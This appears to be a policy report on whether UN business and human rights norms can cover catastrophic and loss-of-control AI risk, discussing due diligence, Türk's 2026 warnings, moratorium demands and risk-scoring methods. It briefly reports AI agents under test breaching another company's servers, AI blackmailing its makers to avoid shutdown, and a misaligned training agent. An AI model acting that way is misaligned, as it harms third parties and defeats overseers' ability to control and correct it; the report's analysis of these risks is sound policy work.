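# Whether human rights norms for companies can cover catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

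## What do corporate human rights norms require, and what risks would they have to cover?

A company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, must repeatedly decide whether to train its next model and whether to release it. Suppose its staff believe that a model is probably harmless but might harm everyone. The model could simply be a useful product, but it could also help someone kill on a mass scale or act outside its developers' control, and no one can reliably estimate the probability of either harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio claimed in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that the leading developers are in roughly this position, admitting that their products pose catastrophic risks while racing to make them more powerful.

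The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have been the main international standard since 2011 for what companies owe the people they affect. They consist of 31 principles for governments and businesses. UN officials explain them with examples of polluted drinking water, unsafe factories and children sewing clothes for a retailer's subcontractor. It is unclear whether the same principles can govern a decision about an AI model that might harm everyone.

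### Where the UN Guiding Principles came from

The United Nations had tried for decades to write rules for companies. The law professor John Knox recounted the attempts in *The Human Rights Council Endorses “Guiding Principles” for Corporations* (2011), written for the American Society of International Law. Governments negotiated over a code of conduct for transnational corporations in the 1970s and 1980s but eventually gave up. In 1999 Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched the Global Compact, a voluntary scheme with very general principles, which thousands of businesses joined. In 2003 a UN body of independent experts proposed a set of Draft Norms that would have given virtually every corporation duties based on virtually every human right. Human rights groups backed the draft, but most corporations fought it. Governments declined to adopt it and asked instead for a special representative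 to clarify existing standards.

Annan chose John Ruggie, a Harvard professor. In his *Presentation of Report to United Nations Human Rights Council* (2011), Ruggie recalled starting work "amidst divisive debates among stakeholders and little consensus among States". He dropped the central claim of the Draft Norms and argued that human rights law binds states but places no direct obligations on companies, with the possible exception of the worst international crimes, such as genocide and slavery. He said companies still have a responsibility to respect human rights, but one that comes from what society expects of them. The Human Rights Council welcomed his framework in 2008 and endorsed the finished principles by consensus on 16 June 2011.

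The framework has three pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through laws, regulation and courts. Human rights law already imposed this duty. It is a duty of conduct, so a state does not breach it merely because a company does harm, but may breach it by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent or punish the harm. The second is the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, which applies to every business whether or not its government meets its own duty. The third is access to remedy, meaning that people harmed by a business should be able to turn to a body or process that can put the matter right, such as a court, a regulator or a complaints process.

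The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) create no new obligations under international law, as Ruggie stated on the opening page. Larry Catá Backer's *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2025) describes the corporate principles as expectations rather than mandatory obligations. Backer notes that such expectations can still have severe effects, and that a state can turn them into law within its jurisdiction. On the day the Human Rights Council endorsed the principles, Human Rights Watch (2011) complained that the Council had created no mechanism to ensure that anyone put them into practice.

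The Council created a working group of five experts but, as Knox reported, did not explicitly authorize it to receive complaints from victims. It also did not appoint a body with the final say on what the text means, which Backer (2024), in *A First Reading of Definitive Text*, thinks leaves room for a wide range of readings. If an AI developer's lawyers conclude that a remote chance of catastrophe is not a "potential adverse human rights impact", and a campaign group concludes that it is, no UN body has the authority to settle the disagreement.

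### The corporate steps, applied to a hiring tool

Principles 11 to 24 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies. Their core demand is that a company should avoid infringing people's rights and address the harms in which it is involved. A company need not promote human rights, and the UN's interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), states that doing so does not offset harm to people. The responsibility covers all internationally recognised rights. At a minimum, these are the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two 1966 covenants that turned it into treaty law, along with the International Labour Organization's basic labour rights, which include freedom from discrimination at work.

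Small companies have the same responsibility as large ones. Their procedures can be simpler, but the severity of the possible harm matters more than the number of staff. The guide gives the example of a firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict zone and needs safeguards that match the danger. By the same reasoning, a small AI developer could not use its size to excuse weak safeguards if its model could cause grave harm.

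To illustrate the steps, suppose a software firm sells employers a tool for ranking job applications. The firm trained the tool on past hiring records, and the tool learned past recruiters' habit of ranking women below men with the same qualifications.

**Policy commitment.** The firm should already have a public statement, approved at its most senior level and informed by relevant experts, that it will respect human rights and expects its staff and business partners to do the same. The firm has to run in a way that is consistent with the statement, and the UN commentary specifically mentions financial incentives and lobbying. A firm that pledges non-discrimination but pays its managers only for shipping quickly has therefore not met the standard.

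Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds out what harm it may do to people and deals with it. It begins with **identifying impacts** and should start as early as possible in a new activity. It concerns risks to rights-holders (the people whose rights are at stake), which a check for lawsuits and bad publicity would miss. According to the commentary, a company should work out how its activities could affect particular people in the setting where it operates. For the hiring tool, the people are job applicants and the right is equal treatment in employment. The firm can feed the tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. It should also talk to job-seekers and groups that represent them, because they may know of problems the test would miss, such as a penalty for years spent raising children. A handbook from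 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, recommends assessing AI in this way from design through to deployment. The firm would therefore test before launch, again when it makes a major change or enters a new market, and periodically after that.

Someone inside the firm needs the authority and budget to respond to the findings, including by holding back the product. How much the firm must do depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through a business partner. Since the tool's design helps produce the discrimination, the firm at least contributes, and should stop doing so by retraining the tool or withdrawing it. It should also use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of the employers who make the final choice. For example, its contracts might require a person to review every rejection. If an employer refuses and the firm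 cannot find more leverage, it should consider ending the relationship. If the firm cannot address all its human rights problems at once, under Principle 24 it should begin with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to repair.

The firm then tracks whether the fix worked. It can compare the rates at which men and women reach the interview stage each quarter. It should also ask applicants and employers for their views, since the principles call for feedback from the people affected as well as indicators.

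A company should be ready to tell outsiders what it found and how it responded, in enough detail for them to judge whether the response was adequate. It can withhold legitimate trade secrets. The principles call for formal public reports where the risk of severe harm is high.

**Remediation.** Some women have already lost interviews they should have had. The firm contributed to this, so it should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, which could be a fresh review of their applications, or compensation and an apology. Its own complaints channel would help it catch such cases early, provided that applicants know about it and that using it does not stop them from going to court. If the firm had only been linked to the harm, it could have left the remedy to others.

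These norms apply wherever the firm operates. In a country with no law against sex discrimination, the firm should still respect people's right to be free from it. Where local law conflicts with that right, the firm should look for ways to honour the principle behind the right.

### Three kinds of extreme risk

Frontier developers worry about risks far greater than a biased hiring tool, though that is also serious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest survey of these risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Frontier AI is the most advanced general-purpose AI.

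*Low-probability, civilization-scale harm* is a chance of mass death or of the collapse of the institutions people depend on. This is catastrophic risk, and the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future is existential risk. For the more speculative AI risks, the probability may be unknown rather than small. A dam engineer estimating a one-in-ten-thousand-year flood has river records to use. For these AI risks, Bengio and colleagues point to modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument, and the experts they cite range from people who find human extinction plausible to people who think AI will never have the necessary abilities.

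*Misuse of released capabilities* means using a model to do harm that its developer did not intend. The abilities involved are usually dual-use. A system that finds flaws in software, for example, can help an engineer repair them or a criminal break in. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Misuse is much harder to prevent when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run a copy, remove the safeguards more easily and use it unmonitored, and the company cannot recall it.

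Definitions of *loss of control* vary in strictness. For Bengio and colleagues, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, but it includes cases where people passively cede control as well as those where AI systems actively undermine it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN body of 40 experts, defines loss of control more broadly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

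Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, is the usual explanation for how loss of control could happen. It does not require malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training examples were sound, but the agent had learned to reach the location instead of the coin. A misaligned goal becomes dangerous when the system also has the ability and access to pursue it.

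Assessments of how close AI is to loss of control have changed quickly. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on research from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. By September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had identified a real event that combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In that event, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. People halted the breach, so it does not meet the stricter definitions of loss of control. The panel does not predict that something worse will follow, but it does not accept that uncertainty as a reason to think these systems will stay controllable. Bengio chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the panel, so the change in tone does not come from one camp replacing another.

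These categories overlap. Misuse and loss of control are ways harm can happen, and most instances of either would be far smaller than a catastrophe. Civilization-scale harm is defined by its size and likelihood, whatever its cause.

### Where these risks strain the framework

The UN Guiding Principles do not exclude dangers of this kind. They cover potential as well as actual harms, call for assessment before an activity begins, and prioritize the gravest harms. The rights they protect include the right to life. But a developer runs into trouble when it tries to follow the same steps as the hiring firm.

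One difficulty is **probability**. The hiring firm can measure its tool's bias by running ten thousand applications through it, but a developer has no comparable data on an event that has never happened. Under the United Nations guide, severity is the predominant factor in human rights risk, and probability is secondary in deciding what to address first. Taken literally, this means companies should give catastrophic risks very high priority. But the principles set no minimum probability for a risk to count, and without one, almost any powerful technology might qualify for that priority.

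Companies applying the framework also look for identifiable victims. A firm can identify job applicants and ask them what went wrong. A catastrophe could have billions of victims, but no one can say who they would be when the training decision is made, and some might not be born yet. The principles allow a company to consult independent experts when it cannot consult the people affected. This is sensible when the company cannot reach a particular community, but it is harder to accept as a substitute for consulting everyone.

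**Responsibility for the harm** was clear enough in the hiring case because the firm's own design was at fault. It is less clear if a stranger uses a released model to make a weapon, because the deaths then also result from that person's crime. If an AI system acts against its instructions, there may be no other wrongdoer. Leverage means influence over whoever is doing the harm, so in that case it has no obvious target, and the company's responsibility depends on whether to treat the system's conduct as the company's own.

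The norms also call for **remedy**, as when a firm reconsiders a rejected applicant and pays her for what she lost. The United Nations list of remedies includes apologies, compensation, fines and guarantees of non-repetition. Nearly every remedy on the list requires either a survivor to receive it or a working institution to impose it. The main exception is the injunction, a court order that can stop a harm in advance, but someone would have to seek it while the catastrophe was still only a possibility.

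## What have human rights bodies said about extreme AI risk?

On 30 May 2023 more than 350 AI professionals, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority". Many human rights advocates, who had spent years documenting harms AI was already causing, distrusted the statement. By September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, was expressing the same fear of extinction to the Human Rights Council. Concern has grown faster than explanations of how the UN Guiding Principles would apply to such a risk, and several measures human rights bodies now ask for come from outside the principles.

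### The reply to the extinction warning

Amnesty International, in *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023), saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement, because the people warning about the end of civilization were building the technology, and their companies had the power to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. Amnesty pointed them to human rights due diligence, which the human rights community had already developed. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, also responded to the extinction warnings by calling for due diligence on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

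Amnesty's ironic response to the warning addresses who should act, not whether AI could cause extinction. It is persuasive about who should act, because an executive who believes his product might kill everyone need not wait for a treaty. But the response was incomplete, because due diligence tends to find the harms a company looks for. A developer can check a chatbot carefully for bias and leaks of personal data without learning anything about whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

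### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some advocates thought the warnings did damage. A symposium article for Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that interest in generative AI had moved the debate from real-world harm to "so-called 'existential risk'", the technology industry's own story. The article linked this shift to who gets to take part in the debate. If the worst danger is a future system that escapes control, the obvious experts are the people building such systems, but if it is a facial recognition system that leads police to arrest the wrong man, the experts include that man and his lawyer.

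In *UN Global Digital Compact*, the digital rights organisation Access Now complained that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" was draining regulators' energy while AI-powered surveillance violated people's rights. It also thought that the international debate, with its emphasis on spreading access to computing power, data and talent, suited companies that wanted to avoid strong regulation.

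These complaints contain a prediction, a claim about motives and a claim about attention, and each could be true or false regardless of the others. The prediction has held up least well. "Never" was a strong word for a technology changing so fast, and in July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it was a real example of something that had once been science fiction.

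The claim about motives is harder to dismiss, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it and may hope to help write the rules. But a bad motive does not make a warning false. Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she said that people cannot trust what "these self-interested billionaires" say, but should believe them that the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation to hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm.

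The remaining concern is that legislators have limited time, so a committee that spends its session on runaway AI has less for the software that decides who gets welfare payments. How much this matters depends on whether the two problems need different laws. Some measures would help with both. A duty to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that encourages a suicide as well as an agent that breaks out of a test, and an independent auditor could check for both discrimination and weapons knowledge. Other measures would help with only one. Rules that apply only to the largest models would miss a small, crude program that wrongly accuses families of fraud, and a ban on facial recognition would do nothing about engineered viruses. The risk of distraction is therefore a fair reason to avoid laws that cover only frontier models, but not a reason for governments to ignore those models.

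Mary Robinson, who once held Türk's post, had already signed a declaration that treated catastrophic risks and present harms together. It was published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, and its other signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford, a professor of AI at the University of Southern California. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* likewise lists "systematic human rights violations" alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and warns that meaningful human control will become harder to exert.

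### Guidance on AI before September 2026

In June 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, the Human Rights Council's five experts on the UN Guiding Principles, published a report on how governments and companies buy and deploy AI systems. The report does not cover how AI is developed. If a hiring tool were biased, for example, the report would cover the employer that bought it but not the firm that trained it.

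The omission matters more for frontier AI because some of the danger arises before there is a customer. A developer can lose control of a model while testing it, and a thief can steal the model's weights before launch. A buyer such as a health ministry can give the developer a reason to run safety tests by refusing to sign a contract until it sees the results, but it cannot undo the decision to train the model.

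The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, issued its own AI guidance for companies in February 2026. The OECD has a parallel set of norms, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in which governments recommend conduct to companies. A 2023 revision extended the due diligence expected of companies to the development of technology as well as its sale and use. Unlike the UN Guiding Principles, the Guidelines have a standing route for complaints. Each participating government runs a National Contact Point, an office that can hear a complaint against a company and offer to mediate, but cannot force the company to take part or to pay anyone.

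Türk's office addressed the whole lifecycle of AI systems in a report dated 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report clarifies what international human rights law requires of states throughout that lifecycle and makes human rights due diligence the foundational concept. The lifecycle includes development, so the report covers the stage that the Working Group had left out.

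Three weeks later, 180 practitioners, policymakers and advocates met at the UN's Geneva headquarters. Participants launched a programme to build human rights due diligence into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Its organisers were B-Tech, the project through which Türk's office applies the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies, and BSR, a sustainability consultancy and business network. Work at the design stage could matter a good deal for extreme risks, because the designers of an AI agent decide, for example, whether it can reach the internet during a test and who can shut it down.

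Human rights bodies were also losing patience with voluntary measures. In November, UN News (2025) reported Türk as saying that courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, Thailand and elsewhere had recently ruled that companies can be answerable for abuses connected with their business. He was talking about business in general, and concluded that legal obligations increasingly back the duty to respect human rights. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, the think tank that had recommended due diligence in 2023, made a similar case about AI in May 2026. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argued that developers of the most consequential systems have responsibilities that self-regulation cannot discharge. It called for companies to be bound to take steps that frontier developers would recognise as safety measures: disclosing risks before deployment, submitting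 to independent audits and carrying out structured red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

In February 2026, Türk was still emphasising familiar harms. He warned at an AI summit in India that without urgent guardrails AI could deepen inequality and amplify bias (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). He also called for impact assessments and drew a comparison with drug testing. That comparison was close to much of what he would ask for in September, because a drug company must satisfy an outside regulator before it sells a drug.

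### Türk's speech of 7 September 2026

Türk's opening speech to the Human Rights Council's autumn session was mostly about war, repression and discrimination around the world. In a short passage of the speech, *HRC 63* (2026), he introduced AI as a threat that is "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" and agreed with people inside the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He called AI "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test or blackmails its makers to avoid being switched off. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) connected the remark partly to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

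He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late. As a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines that no developer may cross. He also asked for independent verification and much stronger collaboration on security within the industry. He said he would write to AI companies to urge them to take the steps within their own control. In the same passage, he still raised older concerns about AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

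Türk gave no probability and did not describe how the catastrophe would happen. When reporters asked for more detail, a spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*. She saw the July incident as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.

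Her explanation describes a harm short of extinction. A long power grid failure could kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival or long-term future. Human rights norms apply much more easily to a blackout than to extinction, because a blackout has identifiable victims and leaves survivors who can bring claims. Türk's office used "existential" loosely enough to cover both, which made its warning easier to connect to recognised rights but left the hardest case, extinction, unexplained.

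### The open letter of 14 September 2026

A week later Türk sent an open letter to countries and AI developers. By then the subject was getting wide news coverage. A researcher at Anthropic had resigned the day after the speech, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another employee, who stayed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

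Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) carries the UN's news report on the letter. Türk wrote that the race towards more powerful AI was a step change towards greater existential risks "to every aspect of our lives". He named the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat. Like the speech, the letter is imprecise. It groups the existing threat to privacy from surveillance with a possible threat to everyone's life at once. Türk also argued more broadly that the world should judge the risks and governance of AI primarily by their impact on human rights.

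Most of his specific requests went to states. He wanted countries with frontier AI companies to regulate them more heavily, which would include:

- requiring companies to report serious incidents
- verifying what AI systems can do
- making human rights due diligence mandatory.

He wrote that the few states hosting these companies have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they do not. He also wanted China and the United States to align their approaches, so that developers could not profit from a race to the bottom between the two. He asked both companies and states to work urgently through international forums towards governing frontier models, "grounded in international human rights law" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

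Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", both for addressing existing harms and for stopping autonomous models from getting around human safeguards. He welcomed the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers "pace the frontier", but objected to relying on self-regulation. He wrote that the world depended almost wholly on "a small number of powerful companies" to choose well for everyone, and that no company should decide alone which risks other people have to accept. He added that the generation now entering adulthood will live with the results of decisions in which it had no say.

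This argument applies even to careful, honest companies. Suppose a developer estimates a one percent chance of disaster from its next model, reports the figure honestly and decides the likely medical benefits justify the risk. The people exposed to it could still object that nobody asked them, and a more accurate estimate would not answer that objection.

### Did he apply the UN Guiding Principles?

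Türk drew on the principles only in part, relying mostly on the first pillar, the state's duty to protect, and much less on the second, companies' own responsibility. The passage on AI in the September speech mentioned neither the principles nor due diligence. The letter included due diligence among the measures that states should make compulsory, alongside incident reporting and checks on capabilities.

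That emphasis is justified because under the second pillar, the company runs the process, from finding the harms to deciding how to respond. A law can punish a developer that skips due diligence or does it badly. But unless the law also sets a limit on risk, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, a choice Türk thought no company should make alone.

Independent verification takes some of that judgement away from the company. The commentary on the principles suggests that outside verification can make a company's human rights reporting more credible, but this is optional and applies to the report, whereas Türk wanted someone to verify the AI's capabilities. An inspector who reads only a developer's documents may not discover that its model can break into servers.

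Red lines depart furthest from due diligence. Under due diligence, a developer whose model can copy itself onto outside computers would consider how severe and how likely the harm could be, then add safeguards in proportion. A red line against this ability would bar the developer from deploying the model at all. That is attractive when nobody can estimate the probability of harm and the harm would be irreversible. The drawbacks are that the rule will sometimes block a model that would have been safe, and that governments have to define the forbidden ability precisely enough to test for it. Türk did not say where the lines should be, although earlier in the speech he had supported a ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

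States have a human rights duty to protect life, which gives them a reason to draw a red line. Human rights are less help in deciding where to draw it, because an expert on the right to life has no special knowledge of which test result shows that a model is too dangerous to run.

### Reactions in the autumn of 2026

The heads of leading AI companies warned the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI could escape human control, help people develop biological weapons and concentrate power in too few hands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. They urged the Council to establish international safety standards. Although they were not responding to Türk, their position overlapped with his on the danger and the need for international rules. But safety standards need not include human rights due diligence, so a company could support the standards while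 opposing a due diligence requirement.

Türk cannot make governments act on his letter, and his standing with some important ones was weak. The United States, one of the two countries he identified as leading in frontier AI, had opposed his new term, as had Russia.

Civil society groups went further than he had. On 29 September a coalition demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on building, releasing or selling frontier AI. It had more than 60 members, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains the full statement. The signatories work on issues such as labour rights, racial justice and surveillance, and they included the existential threat in the same paragraph as mass fraud and the loss of entry-level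 jobs. They also took the industry's own warnings, including its talk of extinction, as an admission that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, and therefore as a reason to regulate.

The signatories set five conditions for lifting the moratorium. Mandatory due diligence on human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives, is only one of them. The others include independent certification before release, with effective means of containment and shutdown, and a ban on capabilities that no one can reliably control, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. Companies would also have to disclose failed tests and what they spend on safety.

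One demand applies the logic of the UN Guiding Principles quite directly. The signatories told investors to pause funding and to use their leverage as shareholders to make companies stop. An investor in a frontier developer knows which company to influence, even when the eventual danger would come from an AI system.

The statement's weak point is its definition of frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause "severe or widespread harm to humans". This resembles how human rights practitioners judge severity, by how grave a harm is and how many people it reaches. Read literally, the definition could cover a recommendation system that spreads disinformation to millions, which few people would call frontier AI. A government enforcing the moratorium would need a narrower definition.

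Other human rights advocates preferred to build on existing standards. APC's *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026) summarises an open letter of 2 October in which 80 organisations and experts welcomed the attention to AI's risks, including the concerns of company leaders and staff. They insisted that these concerns should "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to harms that researchers and journalists had documented for years. They said leading AI companies should commit to the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, or apply them more thoroughly. They also recommended the principles of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and helped publish the letter.

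The two groups wanted nearly opposite approaches to international rules. The moratorium's supporters called for negotiations on a binding global agreement. The October signatories advised against a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator, and favoured several overlapping initiatives. They wanted narrowly tailored AI laws with due process in enforcement, and warned against excluding the public because of urgency. Their position reflects a long-standing worry in human rights work that governments abuse emergency powers. For example, a state with the power to inspect every large computer in the name of safety could use what it learns against dissidents.

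The moratorium's supporters can reply that an open and inclusive process takes years, while companies keep training models. Which side is right depends largely on how soon the danger could arrive and whether anyone could reverse it. A government can amend a flawed law on hiring software after it has failed some applicants, but it may have no chance to fix a law that fails to prevent loss of control. On 30 September the Business and Human Rights Centre, the main online hub for this field, published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

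## Does ranking harms by severity give weight to a small chance of catastrophe?

The advocates in autumn 2026 disagreed about how to prioritize extinction risk and documented harms. The UN Guiding Principles already have a rule for setting priorities, which is that companies should start with the most severe harms (Principle 24). If that rule puts a remote chance of human extinction ahead of almost anything a company is doing wrong today, either the principles already cover catastrophic AI risk or the rule fails when the possible harm is large enough.

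### The case in the text

Shift's *Pillar 2*, a web page from a non-profit that advises companies on the principles, reproduces the official commentary on Principle 14. Under the commentary, severity depends on an impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nothing can return people to their former situation or an equivalent one. Any one of these can make a harm severe. Human extinction would meet all three criteria, since it would kill everyone and could not be reversed.

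Neither Principle 14 nor Principle 24 mentions probability, but the United Nations' 2012 guide does, in increasingly firm wording. The chapter on assessing harms states that low probability "does not offset" high severity. Under Principle 24, the guide adds that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe risk lower priority, and that a company considering delay should take into account whether the harm could be repaired afterwards. A checklist then prompts companies to confirm that they prioritize a severe potential harm "regardless of its probability".

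This strongly supports taking small chances of catastrophe seriously, but the guide explains the principles without changing them. Its most emphatic wording comes from a checklist, and its list of definitions says probability may help a company decide the order of its work "in some circumstances", without specifying which.

The guide also contains no worked example of a harm that is both unlikely and grave. The closest example is the small firm trading minerals from a conflict zone, whose risk is high partly because abuses there are common. To show why delay matters, the guide describes workers who lose their jobs unfairly and then move away to find other work, which makes it harder to reinstate them. Both kinds of harm are familiar, and a company can learn from past cases how often they happen.

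Practitioners use the term *salient* for the human rights issues that deserve most of a company's attention, and salience can depend on likelihood as well as severity. The United Nations guide defines the most salient rights as those "most at risk". Its advice on writing a policy statement equates them with the rights a company is most likely to affect, and suggests privacy and freedom of expression for a technology firm. On that definition, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe could be a developer's most severe issue without being salient. *Why Assess Human Rights Risks?*, by the sustainability consultancy BSR, defines salience as the combination of severity and likelihood. A developer that hired BSR would therefore get a ranking in which likelihood counts for more than the UN guide allows.

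### How assessment tools score likelihood

In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed a detailed method for combining severity with likelihood. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and wrote for the Council of Europe. The Council was developing HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the proposed method, a project team gives each possible harm points for its gravity, the number of people affected and its likelihood, then adds up the points.

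| Gravity | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or minor: 1 | Up to 10,000: 0.5 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Serious: 2 | 10,001 to 100,000: 1 | Possible: 2 |
| Critical: 3 | 100,001 to 1,000,000: 1.5 | Likely: 3 |
| Catastrophic: 4 | Over 1,000,000: 2 | Very likely: 4 |

Leslie and colleagues score a risk by adding up to 6 points for severity and up to 4 for likelihood, a weighting they based on the UN guide. A total of 5 or less is a low risk, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Risk is usually quantified by multiplying the loss by its probability, but they add points because each step on their scales roughly represents a multiplication, as in the steps from 10,000 to 100,000 to 1,000,000 people.

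The score for the number of people harmed is capped at 2, so a harm to two million people scores the same as a harm to all eight billion. If the score kept rising by half a point for every tenfold increase, eight billion people would score 3.5. The likelihood scale also lacks separate steps for very low probabilities. "Unlikely" covers everything from low to highly improbable, and a team can give zero only if it can claim with certainty that the harm does not apply. The cap understates the scale of extinction and the missing steps may overstate its likelihood, but there is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out.

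The score is meant only for deciding at the outset how much consultation and risk management a project needs. In the fuller assessment that follows, Leslie and colleagues propose that teams set priorities by severity and either leave out probability or consider it second, in line with UN guidance.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) does not keep the points. It has teams consider gravity, scope, reversibility and probability, and leaves each team or public authority to decide how to combine them. Dropping the points removed the cap on people and the false precision of a total, but it also removed some protection against an unlikely catastrophe. A team may stop at an early sorting stage if the impacts it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". The methodology also allows a range of responses to serious potential impacts, so a careful team could keep an unlikely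 catastrophe under review, but a hurried one could cite the same text to drop it, although the UN guide rejects low probability as a sufficient reason.

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, tested models directly. They took scale, scope and remediability from the UN Guiding Principles and added likelihood, following BSR. An evaluator using their framework starts with a specific use of a model, picks out the tasks in which its output could harm someone's rights, and designs measurements for those tasks.

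In a case study of political journalism, Raman and colleagues tested five language models on news writing about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A model that repeated the claim without correcting it would harm readers' access to information, and could do particular harm to Haitian communities. Under the framework, the share of outputs with such faults measures likelihood. Raman and colleagues did not measure remediability because it depends on who is using the model. A newspaper's editors might catch an error that a website without editors would publish.

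They also take into account how often people use a model for the task, which matters for rare failures. If a model gave dangerous instructions once in ten million requests and handled a billion requests a day, it would give them about a hundred times a day. Nobody can measure the likelihood of extinction this way, because it could happen only once. Testers can measure behaviour that might lead to it, such as an agent trying to break out of a test, but finding none in a limited number of trials doesn't show that it never happens. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3 in *n*. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion with that confidence would take three billion trials without a failure, all closely resembling real use.

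### Two harms, ranked three ways

Suppose a developer must decide which of two problems its engineers will work on first. One of its systems checks claims for a welfare agency and will almost certainly cause the agency to wrongly suspend payments to 20,000 people a year, all of whom get their money back within two months. The developer's newest model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth. No one can estimate a chance of extinction so precisely, but inventing a figure makes it possible to see how changing it affects each method's result.

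| Method | Comes first if the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 | Comes first if the yearly chance is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Severity first | Extinction | Extinction |
| Expected loss | Extinction | Depends on how much worse a death is than a suspended payment |
| Points from Leslie and colleagues | Tie | Tie |

Ranking by severity puts extinction above a suspended payment because extinction is graver, affects more people and cannot be undone. Probability plays no part in this comparison, so the ranking is the same whether the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and new evidence about that chance cannot change it.

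**Expected loss** is the number of people harmed multiplied by the chance of the harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of eight billion deaths comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year the real number would be zero. That is four deaths for every suspended payment, so extinction comes first on any sensible weighting. At one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths a year, or one for every 2,500 suspended payments. A company that considered one death as bad as 1,000 suspensions would then fix the welfare system first, but if it considered a death as bad as 10,000 suspensions, extinction would still come first. At 1,000 suspensions per death, the order changes once the annual chance of extinction falls below one in 400 million.

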